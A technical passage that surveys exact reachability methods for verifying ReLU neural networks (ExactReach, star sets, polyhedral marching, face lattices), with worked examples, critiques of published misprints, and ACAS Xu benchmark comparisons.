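Xiang and colleagues tested the method on a network with three inputs, seven hidden layers of seven ReLU neurons each, and two linear outputs. All weights and biases were random, and the input set was the cube [−1,1]³. They used version 3.0 of the Multi-Parametric Toolbox, which Herceg, Kvasnica and colleagues describe as a complete rewrite of a package for designing real-time controllers (*Multi-Parametric Toolbox 3.0*, 2013).

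The union grew from 20 polytopes after the first layer to 1,250 after the seventh, roughly doubling with each layer. The worst case in the paper is 2⁴⁹, or about 563 trillion. Seven hyperplanes divide three-dimensional space into at most 64 regions, which lowers the bound to 64⁷, or about 4.4 trillion, but this is billions of times the actual number. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* still gives 2ⁿ as the bound for a layer, but notes that many patterns are infeasible in practice.

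ExactReach also spends time on infeasible patterns, because it has to test each one. If the number of polytopes grew at a steady rate, the program tested about 159,000 systems over the seven layers, of which only about 2,500 had a solution. The computation took 1,238 seconds, or about 8 milliseconds per system. At that speed, testing the 2⁵⁰ patterns of a single ACAS Xu layer would take about 280,000 years. Unsurprisingly, ExactReach failed to verify any ACAS Xu network within 24 hours when Zago and colleagues tried it.

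The tests for different patterns are independent, so a program can run them in parallel. Xiang and colleagues cut the time to 705 seconds by doing this on what they describe as a four-core processor. The processor, an Intel i5-4200U, has two physical cores that run four threads, which may explain why the program ran only 1.76 times as fast.

To validate the result, Xiang, Tran and Johnson computed the network's outputs for 8,000 points in the input cube, and all the outputs lay inside the computed set. They give the grid spacing as 0.05, but that would produce 41³ = 68,921 points. A spacing of 0.1 fits better, since 8,000 is 20³.

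A check like this can reveal missing outputs. In the running example, an eighth of the square maps to the part of the spike beyond (1,0), so about 1,000 of 8,000 evenly spread samples would fall outside the printed set. In the experiment, no samples fell outside the computed set, which suggests that the program did apply the projection. The printed formula for the unsafe region also seems to differ from the code, because it uses the third and fourth entries of a vector that has only two, which would cause an error in MATLAB.

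The check can miss small gaps. With a spacing of 0.1, the slab between two neighbouring grid planes contains 5% of the input cube but no sample in its interior. Each output polytope also had only 6.4 samples on average, so some of the smaller ones may have had none.

Sampling outputs also cannot show whether the computed set is too large. In the running example, the convex hull of the reachable set would pass the check with any number of samples, although it contains the unreachable point (1,0.5). A tester could look for such points by picking points from each output polytope and, for each point, using an LP to search that piece for an input that produces it.

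Finally, Xiang and colleagues checked the computed set against two unsafe regions, both squares with sides of length 2. The set intersected the square centred on (0,5) but not the one centred on (0,0).

### Neural networks in a control loop

Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, apply the same method to a network that controls a system over time. At each step, the network g maps the state x to a control g(x), and the next state is Ax + Bg(x). In their example, the matrices A and B alternate between two versions, and the network has four hidden neurons and two output neurons.

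The paper calls the pattern matrices Q_m. Its derivation gives the layer's output as Q_m(Wv + b), where v is the layer's input, but the theorem and the later formulas again omit Q_m.

The condition for the all-inactive case also has a sign error, with Wv ≤ b instead of Wv ≤ −b. For example, a single neuron with input v − 2 on the interval [−1,1] is always inactive and outputs zero. The printed condition becomes v ≤ −2, which has no solution on this interval, so the algorithm would return an empty reachable set and every safety check would succeed.

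Over many time steps, the number of polytopes becomes unmanageable, so the 2018 method replaces their union with its convex hull after each step. In the example, this was precise enough to prove safety for five steps. Over ten steps, the enlarged set intersected the unsafe region, but none of 400 simulated trajectories entered it, so the result was inconclusive.

Xiang and colleagues describe the version without convex hulls as exact. It is exact only if the program keeps track of which control belongs to which state, but their routine for the network returns only the set of controls. Suppose x lies in [−1,1], the network computes g(x) = −x and the next state is x + g(x). The next state is always 0, but combining every state with every control gives the interval [−2,2]. *NNV* likewise warns that propagating polyhedra through a control loop can make the computed set much too large.

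### The survey's implementation

Liu and colleagues restore the projection in their survey and provide an implementation in the programming language Julia. For each polytope that enters a layer, the program

1. converts the inequalities to vertices, applies Wx + b to each vertex and converts the result back to inequalities;
2. intersects this polytope with the set (I − 2P_h)z ≤ 0 for each of the 2ⁿ patterns;
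3. applies P_h to every non-empty intersection and adds the result to the union.

They call the resulting set "tight", meaning that every point in it is the output for some input, and credit the 2017 paper with showing this. The set in the printed theorem is not tight, as the point (1,−1) shows, but the set given by the survey's formula is. Every point in that set has the form P_h z for some z whose signs match the pattern h, and the ReLU maps such a z to P_h z.

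The printed code has a different problem in wide layers. For a layer of n neurons, it loops over the integers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1, but Julia's default integers have 64 bits, so 2ⁿ wraps around to zero once n reaches 64. The loop then processes no patterns and the layer returns an empty list, so the safety check finds no polytope outside the safe set and returns "holds" whatever the property. At more practical sizes, such as 20 neurons, the code works as intended but tests about a million patterns per polytope.

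The survey also implements a version of Ai2, an approximate method, that runs the same loop and then takes the convex hull of each layer's output. The hull keeps the number of polytopes from growing, but the program still has to test all 2ⁿ patterns and is no longer complete.

### Cutting and projecting one neuron at a time

*Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Tran, Musau and colleagues, 2019), from the group behind ExactReach, presents a version that avoids the loop over patterns. It maps a polytope through Wx + b and then processes the neurons in sequence. For each neuron, an operation called stepReLU cuts the polytope where the neuron's input is zero and explicitly projects the negative part onto that hyperplane.

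Before the cuts, the program uses LPs to find the range of every neuron, and it skips neurons that are never negative. It also deletes the projected part if that part lies inside the active part. In the running example, the cut z₁ = 0 divides the diamond into two triangles, and the projection flattens the left one to the segment from (0,−3) to (0,1). This segment is already an edge of the right triangle, so the program deletes it. The cut z₂ = 0 then gives the triangle with vertices (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) and the segment from (0,0) to (2,0), so the reachable set consists of two polytopes instead of four. However, after deleting parts, the program can no longer trace an output back to all the inputs that cause it.

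The pseudocode has a misprint here as well. The branch for neurons that need a cut requires a negative minimum and a maximum of at most zero, but the maximum should be positive. An implementation that followed the pseudocode literally would discard every polytope that a neuron's hyperplane crosses. The text and the illustration describe the operation correctly.

The program cuts only nonempty polytopes, which is a more important change from the 2017 method than the better parallel execution that Tran and colleagues give as the main difference. The 2017 method already ran in parallel, and no realistic number of processors could work through 2⁵⁰ patterns. In the seven-layer experiment, assuming steady growth again, the newer approach would need at most about 17,400 crossing tests instead of 159,000 emptiness tests.

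The change made it feasible to analyze some ACAS Xu networks. Using four cores, Tran and colleagues proved the six cases below safe. The two numbers identify each network by its previous advisory and time until loss of vertical separation.

| Property | Network | Output polytopes | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 4 | 345 | 4,638 s |
| 3 | 2, 9 | 188 | 2,138 s |
| 3 | 5, 9 | 107 | 1,037 s |
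| 4 | 2, 9 | 16 | 249 s |
| 4 | 3, 8 | 295 | 3,283 s |
| 4 | 5, 7 | 34 | 523 s |

The safety check took less than three seconds in each case. Computing the reachable set took about 10 to 16 seconds per output polytope, compared with about one second in the 2017 experiment, where the layers had 7 neurons instead of 50. Tran and colleagues report that the last two layers usually take more than half of the time, because more polytopes enter them and each polytope has more inequalities.

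These six cases seem to have been favourable. When *NNV* evaluated properties 3 and 4 on all 45 networks a year later, the polyhedron method timed out on most of them, and the comparison with other verifiers left it out.

Tran and colleagues also tested networks that recognise handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, with seven pixels allowed to vary. For a network with 141 neurons, the exact output range was 0.910 to 0.956, close enough to the correct value of 1 to prove the network robust. A fast approximation using one box per layer gave a range of 0 to 10.22. The exact computation took 244 seconds on one core and 142 on four. For a network with 250 neurons, it took 685 and 223 seconds. They state that computation time falls linearly with the number of cores, but these speedups of 1.7 and 3.1 are below the fourfold speedup that would imply. For a network with 1,000 neurons in two layers,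 the computation exceeded the ten-minute limit.

### Where the conversions occur

All three versions store polytopes as inequalities, so the program converts between representations only when it has to write the image of a polytope as inequalities.

| Version | Order of operations in a layer | Steps that can require conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues (2017), corrected | Cut by pattern, then apply P_h(Wx + b) | The map, once for each non-empty piece |
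| Liu and colleagues | Apply Wx + b, cut by pattern, then apply P_h | The affine map, once for each input polytope; the projection, for non-empty pieces |
| Tran and colleagues | Apply Wx + b, then cut and project for each neuron | The affine map, once for each input polytope; every projection |

An advantage of the 2017 order is that its LPs use the coordinates of the layer's input. In the first layer of an ACAS Xu network, each LP has 5 variables, compared with 50 if the program applies the affine map first. The survey's program converts in both directions for every affine map, even when W is invertible and a change of coordinates would be enough.

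In the 2019 version, a piece on which 30 neurons are inactive can go through 30 separate projections. A program could instead apply P_h once at the end of the layer, because setting one coordinate to zero does not affect the sign of any other. It would then have to stop deleting redundant parts early or test for them later.

For the digit networks, the input box has only 128 vertices because just seven pixels can change. If all 784 pixels could change, a program that enumerates vertices to apply the affine map could not finish the first layer.

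## Keeping each piece in input space with an affine map

ExactReach has to convert between representations because it writes the image of every piece as a new list of inequalities. A program can avoid this by not computing the image and instead storing each piece as a polytope P of network inputs, together with a matrix M and a vector d. The output piece is then the set of all points Mx + d with x in P, written MP + d.

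### Passing the pair through a layer

At the start, P is the input set, M is the identity matrix and d is zero. Each layer then changes the stored data as follows:

- The weights W and biases b replace M by WM and d by Wd + b. P stays the same.
- A cut along a neuron's hyperplane adds one inequality to P for each part. M and d stay the same.
- An inactive neuron sets its row of M and its entry of d to zero. P stays the same.

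Between two hidden layers of an ACAS Xu network, the first step takes 15,000 multiplications, regardless of how many inequalities P has. No step eliminates a variable, so the program never needs Fourier–Motzkin elimination.

To cut P, the program needs the neuron's hyperplane in input coordinates. If the hyperplane is aᵀy + c = 0 in terms of the previous layer's output y, substituting y = Mx + d gives the pulled-back hyperplane

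(aᵀM)x + aᵀd + c = 0.

Suppose the running example has a second layer with one neuron. Its input is h₁ − h₂ − 0.5, where h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the first layer, so a = (1,−1) and c = −0.5. On the piece where both first-layer neurons are active, M = [[1,1],[1,−1]] and d = (0,−1), so aᵀM = (0,2) and aᵀd + c = 0.5. The second-layer neuron's input is then 2x₂ + 0.5. On the piece where only the first neuron of the first layer is active, the second row of M and the second entry of d are zero, and the input becomes x₁ + x₂ − 0.5.

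| First-layer pattern | Vertices of P | Output Mx + d | Input of the new neuron | Range on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | (1,−1), (1,0), (0.5,−0.5) | (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ − 1) | 2x₂ + 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| (1,0) | (1,1), (1,0), (0.5,−0.5), (−1,1) | (x₁ + x₂, 0) | x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| (0,1) | (1,−1), (0.5,−0.5), (0,−1) | (0, x₁ − x₂ − 1) | −x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 |
| (0,0) | (−1,1), (−1,−1), (0,−1), (0.5,−0.5) | (0, 0) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

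The new neuron cuts the first two pieces and is inactive on the other two, which gives six pieces in total. Its zero set follows the line x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 from (−0.5,1) to (0.75,−0.25), then follows x₂ = −0.25 to the edge of the square at (1,−0.25). This is a bent hyperplane, and the bend lies on the boundary between the first two pieces, where M and d change.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) derives the same affine formula from a larger system of constraints that has a separate variable for every intermediate value in the network. Substitution removes these variables, and M and d contain the result for the current layer.

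### Inequalities or vertices for the input polytope

P can be stored in either representation. The best-known version with inequalities is the star set, which Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, use for exact reachability. A star set consists of a centre c, basis vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a system of inequalities Cα ≤ g, and it contains all points

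c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ with Cα ≤ g.

The basis vectors are the columns of M, the centre is d, and the inequalities describe P. The polytope P together with the affine map given by M and d is also called an AH-polytope, short for an affine image of a polytope in H-representation.

If the program starts with a zero centre and the identity matrix, the coefficients α are the network's inputs. Other starting points can reduce the number of variables. If only seven pixels of a digit image can change, the centre can be the image itself, with one basis vector for each of those pixels, so the LPs have seven variables instead of 784.

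A star set can be passed through the first layer without listing the vertices of the input box, even if all 784 pixels can change. Tran and colleagues computed how far all the pixels of an image of the digit one could change before a network might misread it. For a network with 140 neurons, the exact method gave a bound of 0.0036, compared with 0.00269 for the best of three approximate methods. For networks with 250 to 4,000 neurons, the exact method exceeded the one-hour time limit. Even with star sets, the number of pieces can be too large.

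A program that uses the vertex representation stores the corners of P and computes Mv + d for each corner v when it needs the sign of a neuron. Sotoudeh and Thakur's polygon method works this way, and the face lattices of Yang and colleagues also combine input vertices with an affine map.

Keeping the vertices in input space also avoids the errors that a projection can cause by merging points. The corners of the piece with pattern (1,0) map to (2,0), (1,0), (0,0) and (0,0). This is the redundant list in which the midpoint test found no edges. In input space, the four corners remain distinct vertices of a quadrilateral, with the same edges as before. If a later neuron has input y₁ − 1.5, that input pulls back to x₁ + x₂ − 1.5, whose zero line cuts two of these edges at (1,0.5) and (0.5,1). The active part is the triangle formed by these points and (1,1), and its image is the correct segment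 from (1.5,0) to (2,0).

### Questions about an implicit output

The program has neither the inequalities nor a clean vertex list of the output piece, so it has to translate questions about outputs into questions about inputs. If P is stored as inequalities, these are LPs:

- To maximise g·y over the output piece, maximise (gᵀM)x over P and add g·d.
- To test whether a point y is in the output piece, look for an x in P with Mx + d = y.
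- To test whether the piece contains an output with Gy ≤ g, add the rows (GM)x ≤ g − Gd to P and check whether the system has a solution.

The enlarged system in the third LP also describes every input that causes a violation. Tran and colleagues tested a property that one ACAS Xu network violates and found that 60 of the network's 421 output stars reached the unsafe region. They constructed the complete set of inputs that cause the violation in 0.99 seconds, because the stars already contained the inequalities.

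Computing the output polytope itself still requires a projection, but only once per final piece instead of in every layer. Vincent and Schwager use the formula for invertible matrices where it applies and otherwise eliminate variables. They found that several networks trained to model a physical system were invertible functions, so M was invertible on every piece and no variables had to be eliminated.

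Mapping outputs back to inputs requires no projection, even if M is singular. The inputs in P that lead to a target polytope Ay ≤ b are those with AMx ≤ b − Ad. Vincent and Schwager use this to find starting states from which a system settles into a stable state. In one example, ten time steps of a learned oscillator model formed a network with 33,946 pieces. Because the model was invertible, these starting states formed one connected region, so the program could skip pieces not connected to it. It explored 2,735 pieces in one minute, whereas exploring all of them took 16 minutes.

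Comparing two output pieces is harder. Tiwary's hardness result for containment also applies to implicit pieces, because a polytope given by inequalities and the convex hull of k points (an image of a simplex) are both affine images of polytopes with short lists of inequalities. In the running example, the star method keeps all four output pieces, while the group's earlier polytope method reduced them to two.

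The computation also doesn't get smaller when the affine map collapses a piece to a lower dimension. The output for the pattern (1,0) is a segment with two endpoints, but the program still works with a quadrilateral of inputs. For an image network, the LPs can have 784 variables even when the output piece is a line.

### Star sets compared with explicit polytopes

Tran and colleagues compared star sets with their earlier method for explicit polytopes on 17 pairs of an ACAS Xu network and a safety property. The network satisfied the property in every pair. Both methods ran on 90 cores of the same type of cloud machine, and the polytope method had a limit of one hour per case.

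| Property | Networks | Star sets | Explicit polytopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,481 s | Over 1 hour |
| 2 | 5 | 18 to 77 s | Over 1 hour on all five |
| 3 | 11 | 6 to 44 s | 233 to 2,759 s on ten, over 1 hour on one |

On the ten cases that both methods finished, star sets were 36 to 80 times as fast, with an average of about 50. The paper gives an average of more than 70, which seems to include the timeouts for properties 2 and 3, since counting each as one hour gives about 69. The true ratios for those cases are unknown but higher than the ones calculated from the one-hour limit. For example, on property 2 for network (5,1), the star method took 18 seconds and the polytope method had not finished after 3,600.

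The comparison is fairly direct, because both methods process the layers in the same order and cut along one neuron at a time. They differ mainly in how they handle affine maps and projections. Tran and colleagues also attribute the gain to fast affine maps and halfspace intersections. However, the polytope method also deletes redundant pieces, which affects its running time, and the experiment did not measure this effect separately.

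The paper's other headline figure, a 19-fold speedup over Reluplex, depends largely on the number of cores. On property 3 for network (2,8), the star method took 790 seconds on one core, 80 seconds on ten cores and 31 seconds on 90 cores, while Reluplex took 653 seconds without parallel computing.

Programs that store each piece as inequalities over the inputs and an affine map can also differ greatly in speed. For property 3 on network (3,8), Tran and colleagues' program took 15 seconds on 90 cores. Vincent and Schwager's program, which finds the pieces in a different order, took 20 seconds on one core of a 2013 laptop.

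### Crossing from one piece to its neighbours

The pieces of a network fill the input set without gaps, so a program can start with one piece and reach all the others by crossing shared facets. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching*, Vincent and Schwager's method, works as follows:

1. Run the network on one input and record the activation pattern.
2. Use the pattern to compute M and d for every layer, and pull back each neuron's hyperplane to obtain one inequality per neuron.
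3. Remove the duplicate and redundant inequalities.
4. For each remaining inequality that comes from a neuron, find the pattern on the other side and add it to a waiting list if it is new.
5. Take the next pattern from the list and return to step 2, until the list is empty.

In the extended running example, the input (0.9,−0.5) activates both first-layer neurons but not the second-layer neuron. Its piece is the quadrilateral with vertices (1,−1), (1,−0.25), (0.75,−0.25) and (0.5,−0.5). One side lies on the edge of the square, and crossing each of the other three switches a different neuron. Crossing x₂ = −0.25 activates the second-layer neuron, while crossing x₁ − x₂ = 1 or x₁ + x₂ = 0 deactivates one of the first-layer neurons.

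Step 3 is necessary because only a non-redundant inequality has a neighbour on its other side. On the triangle where all three neurons are active, with vertices (1,0), (1,−0.25) and (0.75,−0.25), x₁ + x₂ is never below 0.5, so the first neuron's inequality x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 is redundant. Deactivating that neuron while leaving the others active would give a pattern that no input produces, because the new neuron's input would be −h₂ − 0.5, which is always negative. A program that followed redundant inequalities would add such patterns to its waiting list.

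The opposite mistake, in which rounding makes a necessary inequality look redundant, is more serious because the program does not cross the corresponding facet. Unless it reaches the neighbour by another route, part of the reachable set is missing.

Crossing a facet can also change more than one neuron. Suppose the first layer has neurons with inputs x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, which together can compute |x₁ + x₂|. Crossing the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 deactivates one and activates the other. Changing only one of them would give a piece contained in that line. Vincent and Schwager prove that the only neurons that can change are those whose pulled-back hyperplane coincides with the facet's, or whose input is zero throughout the current piece. Any other neuron has a non-zero input at some point of the facet, and because the network is continuous, this input keeps its sign just across the facet.

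By Gaines and Bi's bound, a piece has at most ten facets to cross on average for ACAS Xu, and in their experiments the most common number was just below twice the input dimension. Each piece is new only once, so on average about nine of these ten crossings lead to a piece that the program has already found. Step 3, the removal of redundant inequalities, takes the most computation. Besides their bounding-box test, Vincent and Schwager tried ray shooting, the idea behind Clarkson's method, but it did not make their program faster.

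### Searching one layer at a time

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) organises the search by layers. The program crosses between the pieces made by the first layer, and inside each one it crosses between the smaller pieces made by the second layer, and so on. In the running example, it finds the four first-layer pieces and divides two of them at the second layer.

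Within one piece of the previous layer, changing a neuron's state reverses its inequality but leaves the coefficients unchanged. The program can therefore test in advance which of the layer's hyperplanes cross the current piece and ignore the rest. To test for a neighbour, it reverses one inequality and uses an LP to check whether the new system has a solution. If there is no solution, the original inequality is redundant.

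This test also accepts flat pieces. For the neurons with inputs x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, reversing one inequality leaves the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, which is not empty, so the program adds it to its list. The program then reaches the true neighbour by reversing the second inequality. It needs no special rule for coinciding hyperplanes, but it visits some pieces that add nothing to the reachable set.

Xu and colleagues also tested a digit classifier with 60 hidden neurons on 50 images, letting all 784 pixels vary. When each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the program found a misclassified variation of 11 images and proved the other 39 robust. With a limit of 0.05, it sometimes found a misclassification in the first piece and sometimes only after more than 10,000 pieces.

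### Stopping at the first violation

A neighbour search produces finished pieces from the start, so it can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe one. On ACAS Xu networks (1,7) and (1,8), which violate property 3, Vincent and Schwager's program found a violation in 0.01 seconds, while a layer-by-layer program based on face lattices took 5 to 7 seconds. On two safe networks, where both programs had to examine every piece, Vincent and Schwager's took about twice as long.

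The unsafe cases were easy, however. Xu and colleagues found that every network violating property 3 or 4 did so in the first piece their program visited. For most of the networks violating property 2, the program needed up to about 10,000 pieces. Tran and colleagues note that random simulation can find single violations efficiently. Vincent and Schwager argue that layer-by-layer methods must complete the whole computation before reporting a result, but this is true only if they advance all pieces together. A depth-first program finishes one piece at a time, as their method does.

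A more lasting advantage is low memory use. Once a neighbour search has written a finished piece to disk, it only needs to keep the piece's activation pattern in memory, which takes 300 bits for an ACAS Xu network. The patterns for a million visited pieces would take less than 40 megabytes.

*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists several algorithms that explore regions through their neighbours, including one by Gaines and Bi. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* uses this kind of search to explain why a network chose one action instead of another. The program starts at the current input and moves through neighbouring pieces until it finds one where the network chooses the alternative. To explain the original choice, it takes the inequalities of the current piece, adds the conditions under which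 the chosen action has the highest score, and removes the redundant inequalities. Those that remain are the explanation, and removing the others keeps it short enough for a person to read.

### Other activation functions and unbounded inputs

Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025) extend exact star sets beyond ReLU in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*. For an activation function with k linear sections, the program cuts P into at most k parts. On each part, it multiplies the neuron's row of M and entry of d by the section's slope, then adds the section's constant to that entry. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero, so the row shrinks on the negative part but does not become zero. They checked the general version by treating each ReLU in the ACAS Xu networks as an arbitrary piecewise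 linear function. It produced the same number of stars and the same verdicts as the specialised version on all 90 test cases.

They also allow unbounded input sets, which the inequality form handles by leaving out a bound. In one test, Antal and colleagues removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed from property 4. Across 13 networks, this multiplied the number of stars by between 1.8 and 18. On network (1,2), the number rose from 13,143 to 55,061 and the total time from 183 to 958 seconds on eight threads. Most of the additional pieces are bounded, because a cut normally leaves only one unbounded part. Both parts are unbounded only if the hyperplane is parallel to the unbounded direction.

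Larger networks usually require approximation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) says the exact star method is often infeasible for very large networks or high-dimensional systems. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) applies star sets to graph neural networks. Combining information from neighbouring nodes is a linear step, so star sets represent it exactly, but the method encloses each layer's ReLU outputs in a single larger star instead of splitting them.

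## Storing vertices and facets together: face lattices and incidence matrices

Star sets avoid projections, but each crossing test can still take two LPs. If a program stores the vertices of the input polytope instead, the test takes only dot products, but the program must track which vertices share an edge through every cut. Yang and colleagues call the intersection of polytopes with neurons' hyperplanes one of the main challenges for polytope methods. Their 2020 method stores the vertices, the facets and all the faces in between, and records which faces contain which.

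### Faces and the face lattice

An inequality is valid for a polytope if every point of the polytope satisfies it. The points where a valid inequality holds with equality form a face. For the square [−1,1]², the inequality x₁ ≤ 1 gives the right edge, and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 gives the corner (1,1). The trivial inequality 0 ≤ 0 holds with equality everywhere, so the whole square is also a face. A face of dimension k is called a k-face. In d dimensions, the vertices are the 0-faces, the edges are the 1-faces and the facets are the (d−1)-faces.

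The face lattice is the set of all faces, ordered by containment. It is a lattice because any two faces have a largest common face, which may be empty, and a smallest face that contains both. The smallest face containing two corners of the square is a side if the corners are neighbours and the whole square if they are opposite.

A program only has to link each k-face to the (k−1)-faces on its boundary, since chains of these links give all the other containments. The square has nine non-empty faces (four corners, four sides and the square itself) and 12 links.

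### How a cut changes the lattice

To cut a polytope along the hyperplane where a neuron's input h is zero, the program

1. computes h at every vertex and records its sign;
2. marks a face as crossed if it has both positive and negative vertices;
3. computes a new vertex on each crossed edge with the interpolation formula given earlier;
4. creates a new (k−1)-face for each crossed k-face, starting with k = 2 and ending with the polytope itself;
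5. links each new face to the new faces that come from the crossed faces on the original face's boundary;
6. divides each crossed face into a positive and a negative part, and assigns the uncrossed faces to their own side.

Step 4 works because a crossed k-face F has points strictly on both sides of the hyperplane H, so H passes through the interior of F and F ∩ H has dimension k − 1. F ∩ H is a face of both parts of the polytope, since h ≥ 0 is valid on one and h ≤ 0 on the other.

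Step 5 needs no geometric test because the new faces inherit their containments from the crossed faces. If F contains another crossed face G, then F ∩ H contains G ∩ H. The converse also holds, because G ∩ H includes points from the interior of G, and any face that contains such a point contains all of G. The new facet therefore has the same lattice structure as the crossed part of the old lattice, with every dimension lowered by one.

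### Cutting a tetrahedron

One example uses the tetrahedron with vertices A = (0,0,0), B = (2,0,0), C = (0,2,0) and D = (0,0,2), and a neuron with input h = 1 − x₂ − x₃. The tetrahedron has four vertices, six edges, four triangles and one 3-face, the tetrahedron itself.

The neuron's input is 1 at A and B, and −1 at C and D. The edge AB is therefore entirely positive and CD is entirely negative, while the other four edges cross the hyperplane at their midpoints:

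- AC at (0,1,0);
- AD at (0,0,1);
- BC at (1,1,0);
- BD at (1,0,1).

All four triangles have vertices on both sides, so each one gives a new edge. Triangle ABC contains the crossed edges AC and BC, so its new edge joins (0,1,0) to (1,1,0). Similarly, ABD gives the edge from (0,0,1) to (1,0,1), ACD the edge from (0,1,0) to (0,0,1), and BCD the edge from (1,1,0) to (1,0,1).

The tetrahedron itself is also crossed and gives a new 2-face, which is a rectangle. The rectangle's boundary consists of the four new edges, because all four triangles lie on the tetrahedron's boundary.

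The positive part is a wedge. Its six vertices are A, B and the four new ones. Its nine edges are AB, the positive halves of the four crossed edges and the four new edges. Its five facets are the four trimmed triangles and the rectangle. The negative part is a wedge with the same structure. The program did not need to test whether any two vertices share an edge.

### The work for one cut

A face lattice saves more work as the number of vertices grows. To halve the five-dimensional box in the earlier example, a program with a face lattice scans the box's 80 edges and picks the 16 whose endpoints have opposite signs, instead of testing 256 pairs of vertices.

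The cut also removes redundant inequalities without solving any LPs. If a facet lies entirely on the negative side, the positive part does not inherit it. A piece of an ACAS Xu network therefore stores only its facets, while a star set that skips redundancy removal can have up to 310 rows.

Vertices that lie exactly on the hyperplane need an extra rule. In the running example, the cut z₁ = 0 passes through two opposite corners of the diamond, so it creates no new vertices, and the new edge must be linked to those corners. In general, a new face must also be linked to the old faces that lie in the hyperplane and on the boundary of the face that was cut.

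Rounding can produce signs that no hyperplane could give. If a hyperplane almost contains a square face, rounding errors might make the signs alternate around the face's four corners. All four sides would then count as crossed, and the new edge would have four endpoints instead of two. A hyperplane that cuts through a polygon meets its boundary in exactly two points, so a program can count endpoints to detect this error, then repeat the sign checks in rational arithmetic.

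### Affine maps and the lattice of the input polytope

A one-to-one affine map sends each k-face to a k-face and preserves all containments. The program therefore only has to compute the new vertex coordinates, and the links between faces stay the same.

A map that lowers the dimension does not preserve the face lattice. In the running example, the inputs with pattern (1,0) form a quadrilateral with vertices (1,1), (1,0), (0.5,−0.5) and (−1,1). The quadrilateral has nine non-empty faces, but the layer maps it to the segment from (0,0) to (2,0), which has only three. The edge from (0.5,−0.5) to (−1,1) shrinks to the point (0,0), and the vertex (1,0) maps to the midpoint of the segment.

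Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by storing the face lattice of the input polytope with the affine map to the current layer and cutting the input polytope along hyperplanes pulled back through that map. The quadrilateral keeps its nine faces through later layers until another cut divides it.

The size of the lattice therefore depends on the number of inputs that vary, not on the width of the layers. For ACAS Xu, the program works with polytopes of at most five dimensions, although each hidden layer has 50 neurons. Property 4 fixes the intruder's relative heading, so its polytopes have only four dimensions.

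To find the inputs that cause a violation, a program can treat the boundary of the unsafe region like another neuron's hyperplane and apply the same cut.

### Results on ACAS Xu

Yang and colleagues compared face lattices with the exact star sets in NNV, using eight processors and a time limit of five hours. The table gives total times over all the networks to which each property applies.

| Property | Face lattices | Exact star sets in NNV |
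|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,312 s, all 45 networks finished | 14 of 45 networks finished |
| 3 | 511 s | 7,457 s |
| 4 | 296 s | 1,157 s |

Face lattices were about 15 times as fast on property 3 and about four times as fast on property 4. The smaller gain may come from start-up time, because property 4 tends to produce fewer pieces, as it did in the earlier experiment with explicit polytopes.

For property 1, the total of 31,312 seconds is 8.7 hours, or about 12 minutes per network. If NNV ran to the time limit on all 31 networks it did not finish, it spent 155 hours on them.

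ReluVal took 467 seconds on property 1, 67 times as fast as the face-lattice method. This verifier encloses the outputs in intervals and halves the input box wherever the intervals are too wide. Property 1 only requires an upper limit on one output, so ReluVal can stop dividing a box once its upper bound on that output is below 1500. It does not compute the reachable set, so each new property requires a new run.

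Property 2 has the same input box as property 1, so the program could reuse the sets already computed. The reported time of 255 seconds covers only the additional check. This figure is fair for someone testing both properties, but someone testing only property 2 would have to compute the sets first.

Property 2 is also harder to check than property 1. A piece satisfies property 1 if the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1500 at every vertex. The unsafe region for property 2, where that score is the highest of the five, is bounded by four hyperplanes, and a piece can overlap such a region without having a vertex in it. For example, the triangle with vertices (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) contains the point (0.4,0.4), where both coordinates exceed 0.3, but at each vertex at least one coordinate is 0. A program can check for overlap by cutting the piece along the four hyperplanes in turn, keeping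 the unsafe side each time, and testing whether anything remains.

### Time per piece

Total times depend heavily on the number of pieces in a network, so the time per piece is a better measure of the representation itself. For property 1 on network (1,1), the reachable set has 39,810 pieces. In another test, it has 16,760.

| Test | Face lattices | NNV | Face lattices, per piece | NNV, per piece |
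|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39,810 pieces | 82 s | 4,203 s | 2.1 ms | 106 ms |
| 16,760 pieces | 25 s | 635 s | 1.5 ms | 38 ms |

These figures are elapsed times on eight processors, so the processor time per piece could be up to eight times as long. The face lattices were 51 times as fast in the first test and 25 times as fast in the second.

Most of this gain plausibly comes from avoiding LPs. For a piece with 32 vertices, checking the signs of all 300 hidden neurons takes about 48,000 multiplications once the hyperplanes are available in input coordinates. A star set may need 600 LPs for the same neurons. Some of the gain may also come from other differences between the implementations.

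Yang and colleagues also tested microbenchmarks in which they divided the input sets of the networks N2, N3 and N4 into 1,024 subsets before the analysis. This gives all the processors independent work from the start, but a piece that extends over several subsets counts once for each, so the piece counts for these networks are higher than the number of activation patterns that occur. The time per piece is less affected.

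On N4, the face-lattice method took 803 seconds, while Marabou took 157. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex, and its divide-and-conquer mode splits the input set and searches the parts in parallel. Like ReluVal, it checks a single property of the network and does not need to compute every piece.

### The number of faces

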